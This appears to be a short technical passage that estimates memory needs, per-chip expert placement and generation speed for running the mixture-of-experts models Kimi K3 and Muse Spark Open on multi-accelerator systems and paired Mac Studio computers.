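Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on systems with 64 or more accelerators connected by fast links. At 4 bits each, its 2.78 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would leave almost no room for KV caches on eight chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each. With 64 chips, each chip holds 14 of the 896 routed experts in every layer. The weights then take up about 22 gigabytes per chip, which leaves room for the caches of many requests.

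Meta presents Muse Spark Open as a model for two Mac Studio desktop computers. Each has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold all 816 billion parameters at 8 bits. Meta gives no generation speed, but each computer reads 1.2 terabytes per second from memory, and each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of active weights. The two could therefore generate at most 29 tokens per second if they work one after the other. An equally good dense model four times the size of the active part could reach only about 7 tokens per second.

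Those 29 tokens per second are for one user. Muse Spark Open activates 5.1% of its parameters, so each token can select at most about 5% of the routed experts. With eight simultaneous requests, the computers would have to read between 6.7 and 8 times as many routed experts at each step, so serving all eight together would be little faster than serving them one at a time.
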